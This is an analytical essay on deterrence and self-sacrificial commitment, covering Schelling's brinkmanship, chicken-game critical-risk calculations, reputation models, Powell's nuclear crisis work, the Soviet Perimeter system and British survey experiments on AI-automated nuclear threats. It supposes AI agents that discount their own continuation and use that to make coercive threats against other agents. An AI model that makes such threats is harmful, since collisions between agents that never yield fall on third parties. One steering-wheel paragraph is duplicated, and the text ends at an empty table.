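# Self-sacrificial commitment and the credibility and danger of AI deterrence

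## Deterrence, credibility and the threat that would destroy its maker

Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening to harm whoever takes it. Parents, police forces, trade unions and nuclear states all practice it. In many everyday cases, carrying out the threat would do its maker little harm, and the target has no special reason to doubt it. Deterrence is harder when carrying out the threat would ruin its maker. A government that answers an attack on its ally with nuclear weapons can expect a nuclear attack in return, and a potential attacker may reason that no government would choose this. Such a threat has little credibility, meaning that the target thinks its maker is unlikely to carry it out.

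A self-sacrificial commitment is a commitment to act for a group, a value or a principal (the person or organization an actor represents) even if doing so destroys the actor. If others believe an actor has such a commitment, it can make threats that would be unconvincing from most people.

### Two climbers on one rope

The economist Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, illustrated the difficulty with two adversaries roped together at the edge of a chasm. Barash (2020), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance*, retells the scene as a quarrel between mountaineers. One climber could threaten to jump unless the other gives her what she wants. The threat is about as large as it can be, because the rope would pull both of them down. But her partner will probably ignore it, because jumping would be suicide and she gives no sign of wanting to die.

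The climber can instead step onto the brink, which Schelling described as a curved slope rather than a sharp edge where one can stand safely and decide whether to jump. The slope gets steeper toward the chasm, and it is so irregular that neither the climber nor an onlooker can tell exactly how great the risk of slipping is. She does not have to persuade anyone that she would choose death, because she may fall despite her best efforts. Each further step adds to the danger for both climbers. Brinkmanship means raising a shared risk of disaster in this way, step by step, until one side yields.

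*The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott, 2023) applies the same reasoning to nuclear powers, which cannot credibly threaten mutual annihilation and so manipulate the risk of it instead. Barash grants that this tactic can make a threat more credible, but objects that it leaves everyone's survival to chance and that measures meant to raise credibility can leave all sides less secure. The objection is hard to dismiss because the tactic depends on real danger. In Schelling's example, nobody believes a passenger in a rowing boat who says he will tip it over and drown everyone. He can get attention by rocking the boat, but he must really put it at risk.

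Brinkmanship, then, is a substitute for a threat that nobody believes. A climber known to be ready to die for her cause needs the slope less, because she can threaten to jump and be believed.

### Threats, warnings and commitments

In Schelling's narrow sense, someone makes a "threat" when he declares that he will respond to some event in a way he would plainly prefer not to if the event happened. If he would want to respond that way anyway, Schelling preferred the word "warning". For example, a homeowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is normally giving a warning, while one who says he will shoot is normally making a threat.

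Under this distinction, someone who really would rather die than give way is issuing a warning when he says so. He does not have to bind himself to act against his wishes, but he still has to convince the other side that he is telling the truth, and Schelling noted that true information can also be hard to convey.

Everyone else needs a commitment, a step that makes a later action certain or more likely, even if that action would then harm them. Schelling (1956) had already made this argument in *An Essay on Bargaining*, which became a chapter of the 1960 book. The threatener has no incentive to carry out the harmful act, either before the event or after it. He does have an incentive to bind himself in advance, because the threat, not its fulfillment, achieves his purpose. The more certain he makes the punishment, the less likely he is to have to inflict it. Schelling explained this with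 the legal idea of the "last clear chance" to avoid an accident. If one driver is going too fast to stop and a second driver realizes this in time, avoiding the crash is entirely up to the second.

A threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target. Schelling argued this against the game theorists Luce and Raiffa, who held roughly the opposite view. He compared two games in which the players ranked the outcomes in the same order, but in one of them the threatener stood to lose far more if the threat failed. The target's best choice was the same in both, provided that the target believed the threat. *National Security Strategy*, a set of university lecture notes by Slantchev (2014), also rejects the idea that a credible threat must hurt the opponent more. The threatener's own loss affects the target's decision only by giving the target a reason to doubt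 the threat, and a threatener who does not regard that loss as decisive removes that reason.

### Deterrence and compellence

Threats can also make people change what they are already doing or give something up. Schelling (1966) introduced the word "compellence" for this in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*. It differs from deterrence mainly in timing and initiative. A driver who parks across a road to deter others from using it can then wait, because any collision would be the other driver's decision. To compel the parked driver to move, the other driver has to approach too fast to stop, which is harder to arrange and more dangerous.

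Compellence also needs a deadline. A demand to withdraw means little without a date, whereas a deterrent threat such as "do not cross this line" can stand indefinitely. The demand to withdraw also leaves open how far. Slantchev criticizes the American ambassador Adlai Stevenson for setting no deadline during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Stevenson said he was ready to wait for a Soviet answer until hell froze over, which gave the Soviets no reason to hurry while they made their missiles operational.

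Deterrent and compellent threats both require an assurance. "One more step and I shoot" influences behavior only if the target expects to be safe after stopping. In deterrence, each day that the target stays back and nobody shoots tends to confirm the assurance. Someone who yields to a compellent threat has less evidence for it and may suspect that a second demand will follow.

A self-destructive threat fits deterrence better than compellence. *Arms and Influence* gives the example of a person who holds a large bomb and threatens to throw it unless somebody moves. The threat is not believable until he throws the bomb, and by then the damage is done. Schelling's solution was to create a small risk that accumulates until the other side complies, such as a 1 percent chance of disaster each week. Someone visibly willing to die might be believed without this gradual risk, and could therefore use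 that willingness to make demands as well as to defend what he has.

### The game of chicken

Game theorists usually model these situations as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to yield and both suffer disaster if neither does. The name comes from a contest in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses face. The numbers below are illustrative, and each cell lists A's result first.

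| | B yields | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 5, 5 | 2, 10 |
| **A stands firm** | 10, 2 | −90, −90 |

A does better by standing firm if it expects B to yield (10 instead of 5), and by yielding if it expects B to stand firm (2 instead of −90). B faces the same choice. There are therefore two stable outcomes, in which one side stands firm and the other yields, because neither side would gain by changing its move alone. The payoffs are symmetrical, so they don't determine which of the two will occur. The 90 is each side's disaster loss, *d*, which is how much that side itself counts as lost if neither yields. Much of the leverage of self-sacrifice comes from the fact that two agents in the same crash can have different values of *d*.

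The game in the table does not match deterrence exactly, because both sides choose at once, whereas a deterrent threat is a plan for reacting to a move that the target makes first. Schelling made the same distinction between an ordinary commitment, which fixes what one will do, and a threat, which fixes how one will respond. In both the game and deterrence, the threatened response would be a disaster for both sides, and each would like the other to be the one who avoids it.

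If A removes its own option of yielding, and B sees this before choosing, B must choose between 2 and −90. B takes the 2, and A gets 10. Slantchev works through a crisis game with the same structure and smaller stakes. A side that escalates alone gains 1 while the other loses 1, both lose 5 if both escalate, and neither gains or loses if both hold back. When neither can bind itself, he thinks it reasonable to predict that each escalates one time in five. Disaster then follows in 4 percent of cases, and each side's average result is −0.2. If one side can first destroy its own means of backing down, the other gives way and the first gets 1 for certain. Military writers call this burning one's bridges. It works only if the other side notices in time and has not done the same thing.

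### Four things that look alike

An actor facing ruin may stand firm for quite different reasons. Observers often treat these reasons as the same, partly because any of them can make a threat credible, but they lead the actor to do different things next.

One possibility is that the actor does not mind being destroyed. Schelling's example is the taxi driver, whom other motorists avoid because they know he does not care about dents and scratches. An agent with no interest in its own survival is an extreme case, and its disaster loss in the table is small. It is not making a sacrifice, since it gives up nothing it values. Indifference also gives the agent no reason to stand firm. The taxi driver pushes into the gap because he wants to get somewhere, and an agent that cared about nothing would have no reason to compete.

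Giving oneself up for others is different, because the person who does so may value life as much as anyone. Gandhi's followers, who stopped trains by lying down on the tracks, need not have been tired of living. They thought something else was worth the risk. Schelling imagined twenty men held up by a robber with six bullets. The men can overwhelm him if they are willing to lose six and have some way of deciding which six. If six volunteer, they are sacrificing themselves. In another of his versions, fourteen of the men overpower the other six and push them forward. The robber faces much the same danger, but this is not self-sacrifice because the six were forced.

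A person who would die for others has a reason for restraint that a merely indifferent person lacks. Someone prepared to die for a city, for example, has good reason not to carry out a threat that would destroy it. The leverage gained from self-sacrifice therefore depends on who else the disaster would harm.

Spite is the wish to hurt an opponent whatever the harm to oneself. For example, a litigant might spend a fortune suing over trivial damages because he wants to see the other party suffer. Schelling observed that a threatener might feign a desire for revenge strong enough to outweigh the harm to himself, but thought this easiest for people who really are vengeful. A spiteful actor's threat is easy to believe because he counts the opponent's loss as a gain. But if he enjoys the target's suffering for its own sake, the target can't be confident that complying will keep it safe, and without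 that assurance the threat gives it no reason to comply.

Finally, a device may bind an actor whose wishes are ordinary. A time lock on a bank vault defeats a robber's threats because the manager cannot open the vault, however much he fears for his life. Slantchev's historical example is Hernán Cortés, who beached his ships in Mexico so that his soldiers could not retreat. Such devices remove the option to yield but leave the payoffs in the table unchanged. Automatic retaliation systems are the most extreme case. If the commitment fails to deter, the actor may regret it immediately, and both sides would like to undo it but may be unable to.

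Real cases often combine several of these. Slantchev treats the Japanese kamikaze attacks of the Second World War as an instance of burned bridges, arguing that the planes carried only enough fuel to reach the American ships. A pilot may have flown out of devotion to his country, but he could not have flown home if his devotion had failed. An outside observer may be unable to tell the motives apart. *The Art of Commitment* discusses a bomb maker in Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent* who walks freely past the London police with explosives under his coat and a detonator in his hand. He explains that the explosives protect him only because of what the police believe about his character. Schelling commented that he might be a fanatic, a faker or a shrewd diplomat. The difference did not affect his safety as long as the police believed him, but it would matter a great deal to anyone trying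 to predict what he would do if they tried to arrest him.

### Why the question arises for AI

AI agents, programs that pursue goals over many steps with limited supervision, now act in large numbers for owners whose interests conflict. Two such agents can end up in a game of chicken over a price, a shared resource or control of a network. Humans enter these situations with a fear of death that nobody designed. An AI agent's values are partly chosen by the people who train it, and they might try to produce an agent that puts little weight on its own continuation, or one that would sacrifice itself for its principal or for humanity. Either trait could look attractive for reasons unrelated to bargaining. For example, an agent that puts little weight on its own continuation may be easier to shut down.

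The same traits could change what the agent can credibly threaten and what other agents can threaten against it. A program's "own end" is also less clear than a person's. Deleting one copy may deprive the agent of nothing it values, yet be a considerable loss to its owner. No published experiment appears to have put a self-sacrificing AI agent into a deterrence game, so any view about whether such agents would make conflict more stable has to rest on formal models, evidence about people, and studies of how AI systems behave in related situations.

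## Why accepting one's own destruction raises bargaining leverage

An agent that thinks little of its own destruction can accept more danger than an opponent who dreads it, and a short calculation shows how much more. Let *w* be what the agent gets if it wins, *s* what it gets if it yields, and *d* its disaster loss. If standing firm brings disaster with probability *r* and victory otherwise, the agent's average result from standing firm is *w*(1 − *r*) − *dr*. Yielding brings *s* for certain. Standing firm is therefore the better choice as long as *r* is below

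(*w* − *s*) / (*w* + *d*)

This fraction is the agent's critical risk, the highest chance of disaster at which it still prefers standing firm to yielding. The numerator is what the agent gains by winning instead of yielding, and the denominator is the difference between its best and worst results.

In the game of chicken described earlier, winning alone was worth 10 and yielding alone was worth 2. The numbers here and in all later calculations from this game are illustrative. With those payoffs, the critical risk depends on the disaster loss as follows.

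| Disaster loss (*d*) | Critical risk |
|---|---|
| 90 | 8% |
| 45 | 14.5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| −2 | 100% |

An agent with a disaster loss of −2 gets 2 from disaster, the same as it would get by yielding. It never yields, because standing firm cannot make it worse off. The critical risk rises very unevenly as the loss shrinks. Halving the loss from 90 to 45 less than doubles the critical risk, while the last step, from 10 to −2, adds 60 percentage points. An agent therefore gains only a little leverage by being somewhat less afraid of disaster than its opponent, and gains most of it by accepting the disaster almost completely.

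The critical risk also shows how far down Schelling's slope each climber will go. A History News Network retelling of the scene suggests that a threat to take a 60 percent chance of falling might be credible where a threat to jump is not. With the payoffs above, the 60 percent threat would be credible only from a climber whose loss from disaster was about 3 or less. A climber with a loss of 90 would turn back at a risk of 8 percent.

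An agent can have a high critical risk and still value its life as much as anyone. If yielding would mean a loss of 80 instead of a gain of 2, its critical risk is 90 percent even with a disaster loss of 90. Governments fighting for survival are in roughly this position. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, concludes that a small nuclear state could generally deter the United States from overthrowing its regime, because the regime would run greater risks to stay in power than the United States would run to remove it. Devotion to a cause may work partly in the same way, by making surrender feel like a betrayal. An agent that cares about nothing has a critical risk of zero, because it loses nothing by yielding.

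### Ellsberg's blackmailer

The economist Daniel Ellsberg developed the idea of critical risk from the point of view of the person being threatened. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), a reprint of his March 1959 lecture, treats blackmail and deterrence as the same art of influencing someone's choice by threats. The victim can comply or resist, and the threatener can then punish or let the matter drop.

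The lecture opens with a gray-haired woman who handed a note to a New York bank teller in December 1958. The note said that the colorless liquid in her glass was acid and that she would throw it in his face. He gave her $3,420. Casselman, in *Daniel Ellsberg and the Science of Extortion*, explains the choice with invented losses. The teller loses 20 if he complies, nothing if he resists and she does nothing, and 100 if he resists and she throws the acid. Complying is better if the chance that she will throw the acid when he resists is more than one in five, so the teller could be right to pay even if he thought she was probably bluffing.

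This means a self-destructive threat can work with much less credibility. According to an article on the lecture at InvestSMART, another robber of the time left with $5,000 after waving what looked like a grenade, although he can hardly have intended to blow himself up. The money did not belong to the teller, and if handing it over counts as a loss of only 1 on Casselman's scale, he should comply even if he thinks there is just a 2 percent chance that the robber means it. Schelling's pedestrians benefit from the same imbalance. In a passage from *Arms and Influence* quoted in Isegoria's *Nations have been known to bluff*, they cross busy streets against the lights and deter trucks by walking in front of them. A collision would hurt the pedestrian far more than the driver, but braking delays the driver by only a few seconds.

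Ellsberg listed being irrational, or appearing to be, among the ways to make a threat plausible when carrying it out would hurt the threatener, and gave Hitler as an example of someone who really was irrational. An agent that accepts its own destruction can make such a threat plausible while reasoning soundly from its own values. Schelling remarked that madmen, like small children, often cannot be controlled by threats, and a sane agent that would lose very little in a disaster is also harder to threaten. An opponent who wants to influence it has to threaten something else that it cares about.

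A high critical risk does not always make an agent more aggressive. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, applied the idea to a government deciding whether to launch a surprise nuclear attack or wait. Waiting is the gamble, because the other side might strike first. The critical risk is the same fraction as before, here the value of peace minus the value of striking first, divided by the value of peace minus the value of being struck first. If American retaliatory forces were very vulnerable, the Soviet Union would have a low critical risk, because striking first would be far better for it than being struck first, and it might attack after an ambiguous warning. Ellsberg therefore wanted the United States to have weapons that could survive an attack, such as missiles on submarines, as long as they did not also greatly improve its ability to strike first. The formula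 implies that accepting destruction makes an agent slower to give up a gamble, so when the gamble is waiting, an agent with less dread of being struck would wait longer.

### Why pretending pays

Suppose A has announced that it will stand firm. B is an ordinary agent with a disaster loss of 90. If B also stands firm, it gets −90 if A is a never-yielder and 10 if A is bluffing, because a bluffer will back down at the last moment. B can get 2 for certain by yielding, so it should yield as soon as it thinks the chance that A is a never-yielder exceeds 8 percent.

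An ordinary A can exploit this by imitating a never-yielder, and a few agents who really accept destruction make a much larger number of these bluffs profitable. B should yield if more than 8 percent of those who announce that they will stand firm are genuine. If 10 percent of agents in A's position are genuine, B should therefore yield even if all the others make the same announcement. If only 4 percent are genuine, B should stand firm if all the others imitate them, but yield if fewer than about 48 percent of the others do.

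Even fewer are needed if an agent will face many opponents in turn. David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed this in 1982, as did Paul Milgrom and John Roberts in separate work. They considered a chain store that faces a possible competitor in each of several towns. A price war costs the store more than sharing the market. In the last town the store has no future competitors to deter, so it will share. The competitor in the second-to-last town can foresee this, so it knows that a price war there would gain the store nothing later. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so the store deters nobody if everyone knows that a price war costs it more than sharing.

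The result changes if competitors think there is a small chance that the owner enjoys price wars. An ordinary owner then has a reason to fight early on, because sharing the market once would show every later competitor that he is ordinary. In Kreps and Wilson's version, keeping one competitor out is worth more to the store than a price war costs. If each competitor has a critical risk of *b* and *n* towns remain, an initial suspicion above *bⁿ* is enough to keep the next competitor out. With a critical risk of one half and ten towns left, this threshold is about 0.1 percent.

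This way of building a reputation depends on surviving the fights. The store can lose money in one town and profit from its reputation in the next, but an agent that destroys itself to carry out a threat won't be around to benefit from the reputation. It can still gain a reputation by holding out through dangers it happens to survive. A group can also gain one from members who died, if opponents expect the survivors to act the same way.

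Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, model a bargain in which either side may be an obstinate type that makes a demand and never changes it. Ordinary bargainers imitate these types, and each side then waits for the other to concede. The longer one side holds out, the more likely it seems to be obstinate, until an ordinary opponent gives up. Levin (2006) compares this to a war of attrition in lecture notes on the model, also titled *Bargaining and Reputation*. The waiting wastes some of what the two sides could have shared, but the delay disappears as the chance of meeting an obstinate type approaches zero.

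There is some evidence that a few stubborn bargainers lead others to act stubbornly. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2023), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested the model in a laboratory experiment and found that subjects imitated the obstinate types that the experimenters had introduced, though some opened with accommodating demands instead. The experiment is weaker evidence of what people would do if they might be killed.

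### When neither side knows who will yield

The game of chicken has two stable outcomes in which one side yields. It also has a third equilibrium, called a mixed equilibrium, in which each side chooses at random and stands firm just often enough to leave the other indifferent between standing firm and yielding.

If B stands firm with probability *p*, A gets 10(1 − *p*) − 90*p* on average by standing firm and 5(1 − *p*) + 2*p* by yielding. The two are equal when *p* is 5/97, or about 5.2 percent. This is lower than the critical risk of 8 percent because yielding now brings 5 instead of 2 if the other side also yields. The same calculation applies to B. If each side stands firm 5.2 percent of the time, both stand firm and cause a disaster in about 0.27 percent of meetings.

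Suppose that A's disaster loss falls to 10 while B's stays at 90. B has to stand firm 5/17 of the time, or 29.4 percent, to leave A indifferent. A's rate stays at 5.2 percent because it depends on B's loss. The chance of disaster rises to 1.5 percent. If both sides have a disaster loss of 10, each stands firm 29.4 percent of the time and disaster follows in 8.7 percent of meetings.

Strangely, A behaves exactly as it did before despite losing most of its fear, while B is as frightened as ever but stands firm almost six times as often. A's average result also falls, from 4.85 to 4.12. B's higher rate is what keeps A from standing firm every time. If B kept to its old rate of 5.2 percent, A would do better by always standing firm, B would then do better by always yielding, and the random pattern would break down.

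That is also a good reason to doubt the mixed equilibrium as a prediction. An indifferent agent has no reason to choose the exact probability that keeps its opponent indifferent, and a small error can upset the balance. If B thinks A will stand firm 6 percent of the time instead of 5.2, B should always yield, and an A that realizes this should always stand firm. The equilibrium is most plausible for similar agents who meet many times in changing pairs, with nothing to show which is bolder. It is much less plausible when one side is visibly less afraid, because that difference gives both sides an obvious clue about who will yield.

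We can also work out who gives in by supposing that either side might be an obstinate type. In Abreu and Gul's model, the only harm from waiting is delay, but we can adapt their reasoning to brinkmanship by adding a risk that disaster strikes at any moment while both sides hold out. An ordinary agent will then keep waiting only if its opponent is likely enough to yield soon. With the payoffs used here, an agent that would lose 90 in a disaster needs its opponent's rate of yielding to be 11.5 times the rate of disaster, while 1.5 times is enough for an agent that would lose 10.

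Suppose that A would lose 10 in a disaster, B would lose 90, and 1 percent of the agents on each side never yield. B has more to lose, so it will wait only if an ordinary A yields quickly. If A has not yielded after a short time, it is therefore probably one of the agents that never yield. A will wait even if an ordinary B yields slowly, so B's holding out is much weaker evidence that it will never yield. B therefore can't build a reputation for obstinacy as fast as A can, and in equilibrium it yields at the very start about 98 percent of the time.

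The table compares the chance of disaster in the two games.

| | Both losses 90 | One 90, one 10 | Both 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random choice each | 0.27% | 1.5% | 8.7% |
| Holding out under continuing risk, with 1% obstinate on each side | 4.2% | 0.14% | 25% |

In both calculations, the danger is highest when two less fearful agents meet. When only one side loses its fear, the danger rises in the first game but almost disappears in the second, where both sides know who is less afraid and the more frightened one gives in early. I would put more weight on the second result for two agents that know each other well, and very little on either exact percentage.

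### Brinkmanship as a contest of resolve

Powell reached a similar conclusion about nuclear crises. He defines a state's resolve as the greatest risk of a nuclear strike it would run to prevail. This is the same quantity as the critical risk, and his formula differs only in a sign because he counts submission as a cost. He compares a crisis to an auction in which states bid with risk instead of money. The state willing to run more risk wins, but both states bear the risk that builds up before one of them drops out.

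If both states know which is more resolute, even if they don't know by how much, there is no crisis. The less resolute state knows it would lose, so it has no reason to run any risk before backing down. Crises happen when the balance is unclear and each state thinks the other will probably back down. As the crisis continues, each learns that the other is tougher than it thought, until one decides that going on is too dangerous or events get out of control.

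States in Powell's model usually stop well short of their resolve, the greatest risk they would accept to be sure of winning. In one example, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 percent or less. A state whose own resolve is 10 percent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 percent, because running more risk would improve its chances of winning but not guarantee victory. Powell also argues that brinkmanship does not require recklessness, since leaders may hate every increase in the risk but hate backing down more.

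His analysis of missile defense comes closest in this work to studying what happens when one side's disaster loss falls. A defense with effectiveness *e* reduces the loss from an attack to (1 − *e*)*d*, so the United States behaves as if it were more resolute. It intervenes more often and pushes harder, and its opponent is more likely to back down. But if the opponent was clearly more resolute at first, a better defense makes the balance of resolve less clear, and the chance of a nuclear attack rises. That chance starts to fall only when the defense is so good that the balance clearly favors the United States. The defense has to be almost perfect before an attack is less likely than it was with no defense.

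Powell stresses that this would not be due to overconfidence. The United States would be better off on average by its own reckoning because it would get its way more often, even though it would also be more likely to be hit. Accepting death should have a similar effect on bargaining. But while a missile defense stops some of the missiles, an agent that stops caring about its own destruction changes only how it counts the damage, so everyone else suffers as much as before if the threat fails.

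Powell's earlier models weaken the claim that the more resolute side wins. *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (Powell 1987) models a nuclear crisis as a series of moves by states unsure of each other's resolve. In that model, the least resolute state sometimes prevails, and some states are more likely to escalate against a more resolute adversary. The mixed equilibrium is therefore not the only case in which an opponent can become firmer. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1988), Powell found that greater resolve could reduce a state's chance of prevailing and its expected payoff, and that reducing misperception could make a crisis less stable.

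These results are easier to reconcile if we separate a state's actual resolve from what its opponent believes about it. In the 2003 model, a state does better when its opponent believes it to be more resolute. If the opponent doesn't recognize the state's greater resolve, that resolve mainly leads the state to stay longer in a dangerous crisis. The finding about misperception is harder to reconcile with the claim that clarity prevents crises. Removing all doubt about who is more resolute does prevent them in the 2003 model, but reducing doubt only partly may not help, just as a partly effective missile defense does not. All of these results concern idealized states, and Powell calls the parameter values behind his 2003 figures only suggestive.

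### One never-yielder, and two

Leverage is greatest when one side will never yield and the other knows it. The opponent then gives way, just as it would if the first side had removed its own option of yielding, and no disaster occurs. The first side doesn't have to raise the risk gradually or bind itself, and its willingness to die does it no harm because the opponent never tests it.

This leverage depends entirely on the opponent's belief that the agent will never yield. If the opponent puts the chance of that at 5 percent, below its critical risk of 8 percent, it should stand firm, and if the agent really never yields, the two will crash. An ordinary agent whose bluff failed could still back down. Undeterrable opponents may also be rare. Powell found little evidence that any "rogue state" would rather suffer nuclear retaliation than back down, and preferred to describe such states as willing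 to run a greater risk than others.

Two agents that never yield are certain to collide. Even perfect knowledge of each other's plans wouldn't help, because neither would act differently. Being the only agent that never yields is an advantage, so each side has a reason to commit first, and the chance that two such agents will meet rises quickly as they become more common. Neither considers the collision worse than yielding, but it harms those who depended on them and anyone else the disaster reaches.

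## How a self-destructive threat is made believable, by people and by machines

In the game of chicken above, an ordinary opponent should give way once it thinks there is more than an 8 percent chance that it faces a never-yielder. It has to judge that chance from outward signs, such as a device, a change in who makes the decision, a public promise, strange behavior or a history of sacrifice. Bluffers can imitate all of these signs, some more easily than others, and an opponent can miss a genuine one.

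### Removing the choice

A driver in a game of chicken can throw his steering wheel out of the window. The other driver has to see this and believe that it was the only wheel. A driver who secretly kept a spare would gain the same advantage without the danger.

In a game of chicken, a driver can pretend to have given up steering by throwing a spare steering wheel out the window. Spare wheels are cheap, so if the trick works, more drivers will carry one. Once fewer than 8 percent of the drivers who throw out a wheel have really given up steering, opponents will stop swerving even for the honest ones.

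Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Delegating Destruction* that a government could commit itself most firmly to a nuclear threat by letting a computer launch the weapons, because a computer takes no account of whether a launch would be suicidal unless somebody programs it to. People would still have to design the system, switch it on and perhaps refrain from overriding it. A government could support its claim to have such a system by testing it openly, announcing it publicly or telling the target privately.

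None of this would settle the matter. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that leaders dislike giving up control, and that no state is likely to share the program's source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. A state that expects to gain from the claim also has a reason to make it falsely. Adversaries would have to rely on spies, intercepted messages and their own judgment of the leader. They might find the claim more plausible from a leader who is losing a war and willing to gamble, or from an autocrat who distrusts his own officers.

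### Handing the decision to someone else

A leader who would hesitate to carry out a threat can give the decision to someone who wouldn't. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) reports that American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These arrangements existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s.

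An officer in that position may be harder to dissuade than a president in peacetime. The attack that the threat was meant to prevent has already happened, and he may have little left to lose. But the opponent has to know about the arrangement in advance. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) reports that the United States kept aircraft in the air around the clock for three decades, with crews who could order a launch if an attack destroyed the command centers on the ground. In a KPBS radio interview (2009), Thompson said that the Americans told the Soviets about these flights to deter them.

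Delegation fails if the leader can quietly take the authority back or if the delegate refuses to act. Economists call the business version strategic delegation, and it has the same weakness. A company's owner can sign a contract that rewards a manager for keeping the company in a market regardless of profit, which should make rivals expect a price war. But the owner can also sign a second, secret contract that cancels the first.

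### Perimeter

The Soviet Union combined delegation with automation in a system called Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand. It was meant to ensure retaliation even if an American attack killed the Soviet leaders. Thompson says it entered service in 1985, while Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, gives 1986, citing the Russian defense ministry. Thompson describes some parts of the process, and Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes others. Together, the parts run roughly as follows.

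1. In peacetime, Soviet nuclear forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If the early-warning system reported an attack, the duty officer at the General Staff would set up a conference call with the political and military leaders. They could then send a "preliminary command", which made it possible to transmit a launch order but did not itself order a launch. It also authorized a reserve command post to give that order under certain conditions.
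2. Perimeter would begin monitoring seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If the sensors registered an explosion, the system would check whether any communication links to the General Staff's war room still worked. If they did, and there were no further signs of attack for a period of probably 15 minutes to an hour, it would shut down, leaving the decision to the surviving leaders.
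4. If the links were dead, launch authority would pass to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker. This could be a senior minister sent there during the crisis or a junior officer in his twenties.
5. If the people in the bunker decided to launch, special command missiles would take off first. In flight they would radio the launch order directly to the surviving nuclear missiles, bypassing the normal chain of command.

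Accounts differ on how much the people in the bunker had to decide. Blair interviewed Russians who had designed and operated the system, and wrote that a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was fully automated. Podvig cites Soviet documents showing that officials discussed an automatic mode in the 1980s, but that the leadership did not support it and the system never operated that way. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation, but it is not known how much freedom the operators had.

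Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who helped build Perimeter, also said that the high command had rejected every fully automatic design. In the early 1980s he visited the system's deeply buried spherical bunkers, where, according to West Hawaii Today (2012), a handful of officers might someday decide whether to retaliate. He stressed to Thompson that these officers *can* launch. When asked what he would do in their place, he said he did not know. The documents and Yarynich's testimony make it more likely than not that launching still required a human decision. If so, the Dead Hand was less of a commitment than its name suggests, because an officer whose country had just been destroyed could still see no point in retaliating.

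Perimeter also failed the simplest requirement of a deterrent, that the adversary know about it. George Shultz, the American secretary of state for most of the Reagan presidency, told Thompson that he had never heard of it, and a leading Soviet arms negotiator said that nobody had told him either. The Soviets did test the system in view of American sensors. On November 13, 1984, according to Blair, a communications rocket took off from the Kapustin Yar test site and relayed a launch order to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew toward Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both missiles, but the exercise looked like an ordinary test, so it did nothing to make the threat more credible.

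The Soviets kept Perimeter secret partly because they feared that the Americans would find a way to disable it. Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, also told Thompson that its main purpose was to restrain their own side. A Soviet leader facing an unclear alarm could switch Perimeter on and wait, knowing that somebody could retaliate even if he was killed. Ellsberg's formula for a surprise attack supports this reasoning. If a leader cares about revenge, assured retaliation makes being struck first less terrible for him, so he can accept a higher risk of attack before he prefers to launch.

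The system could serve this purpose without the Americans knowing about it, but Yarynich thought Russia should publicize it to deter future enemies as well. According to Podvig, Soviet officials had considered a similar proposal to activate the automatic mode in a period of threat and notify the adversary, which would presumably have discouraged an attempt to kill the leadership. Podvig doubts that the Americans would have believed a Soviet explanation of the command system's defensive principles, since they had been skeptical of the Soviet promise in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first.

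The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was still in service. Ryabikhin notes that its capabilities are still officially unknown and mentions unconfirmed reports that it relies on artificial intelligence. An adversary therefore knows that the system exists but not what would trigger it or who could stop it.

### Testing automated threats on the public and on legislators

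No government is known to have used automated nuclear launch to coerce an adversary, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in three preregistered survey experiments in Britain. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia is still led by Vladimir Putin and has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Britain must decide whether to join other NATO forces in attacking the invaders with missiles or strike aircraft.

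The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 participants from the British public. All of them first read an ambiguous threat, in which Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft and said that Russia could detect them, but did not mention nuclear weapons. They then read an explicit threat that Russia would launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO had crossed this red line. About half the participants read that Putin would make the final decision. The others read that an AI system would launch automatically and that a computer, not Putin, would have the final say. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order, and in the automated version they also confirmed that the system was on.

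Making the threat explicit had a large effect. After the ambiguous threat, 35 percent of participants thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56 percent after an explicit threat. Support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 percent.

Automation added to this effect. Participants who read about the automated threat put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing the red line (20 percent, compared with 10.9 percent). The higher estimate of nuclear use explained only about a quarter of the difference in willingness to cross the line, so automation must also have influenced people in other ways. It did not make them significantly more worried about Russia in general, more supportive of military spending or more opposed to nuclear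 disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected all three effects, and suggest that any explicit nuclear threat pushes these attitudes close to their limits.

The second experiment, run in February 2024 with about 1,060 members of the public, left out the statements about who would make the final decision. Telling participants that a computer had the final say might have exaggerated the contrast, since a real system could include an override. Participants still found the automated threat more credible, but its effect on their willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

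In the third experiment, in October 2024, 117 members of the British Parliament read both explicit versions in random order. They put the chance of nuclear use at roughly 39 percent in both cases, but were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated.

| Effect of automation, compared with a human-controlled threat | 800 members of the public | About 1,060 members of the public | 117 MPs |
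|---|---|---|---|
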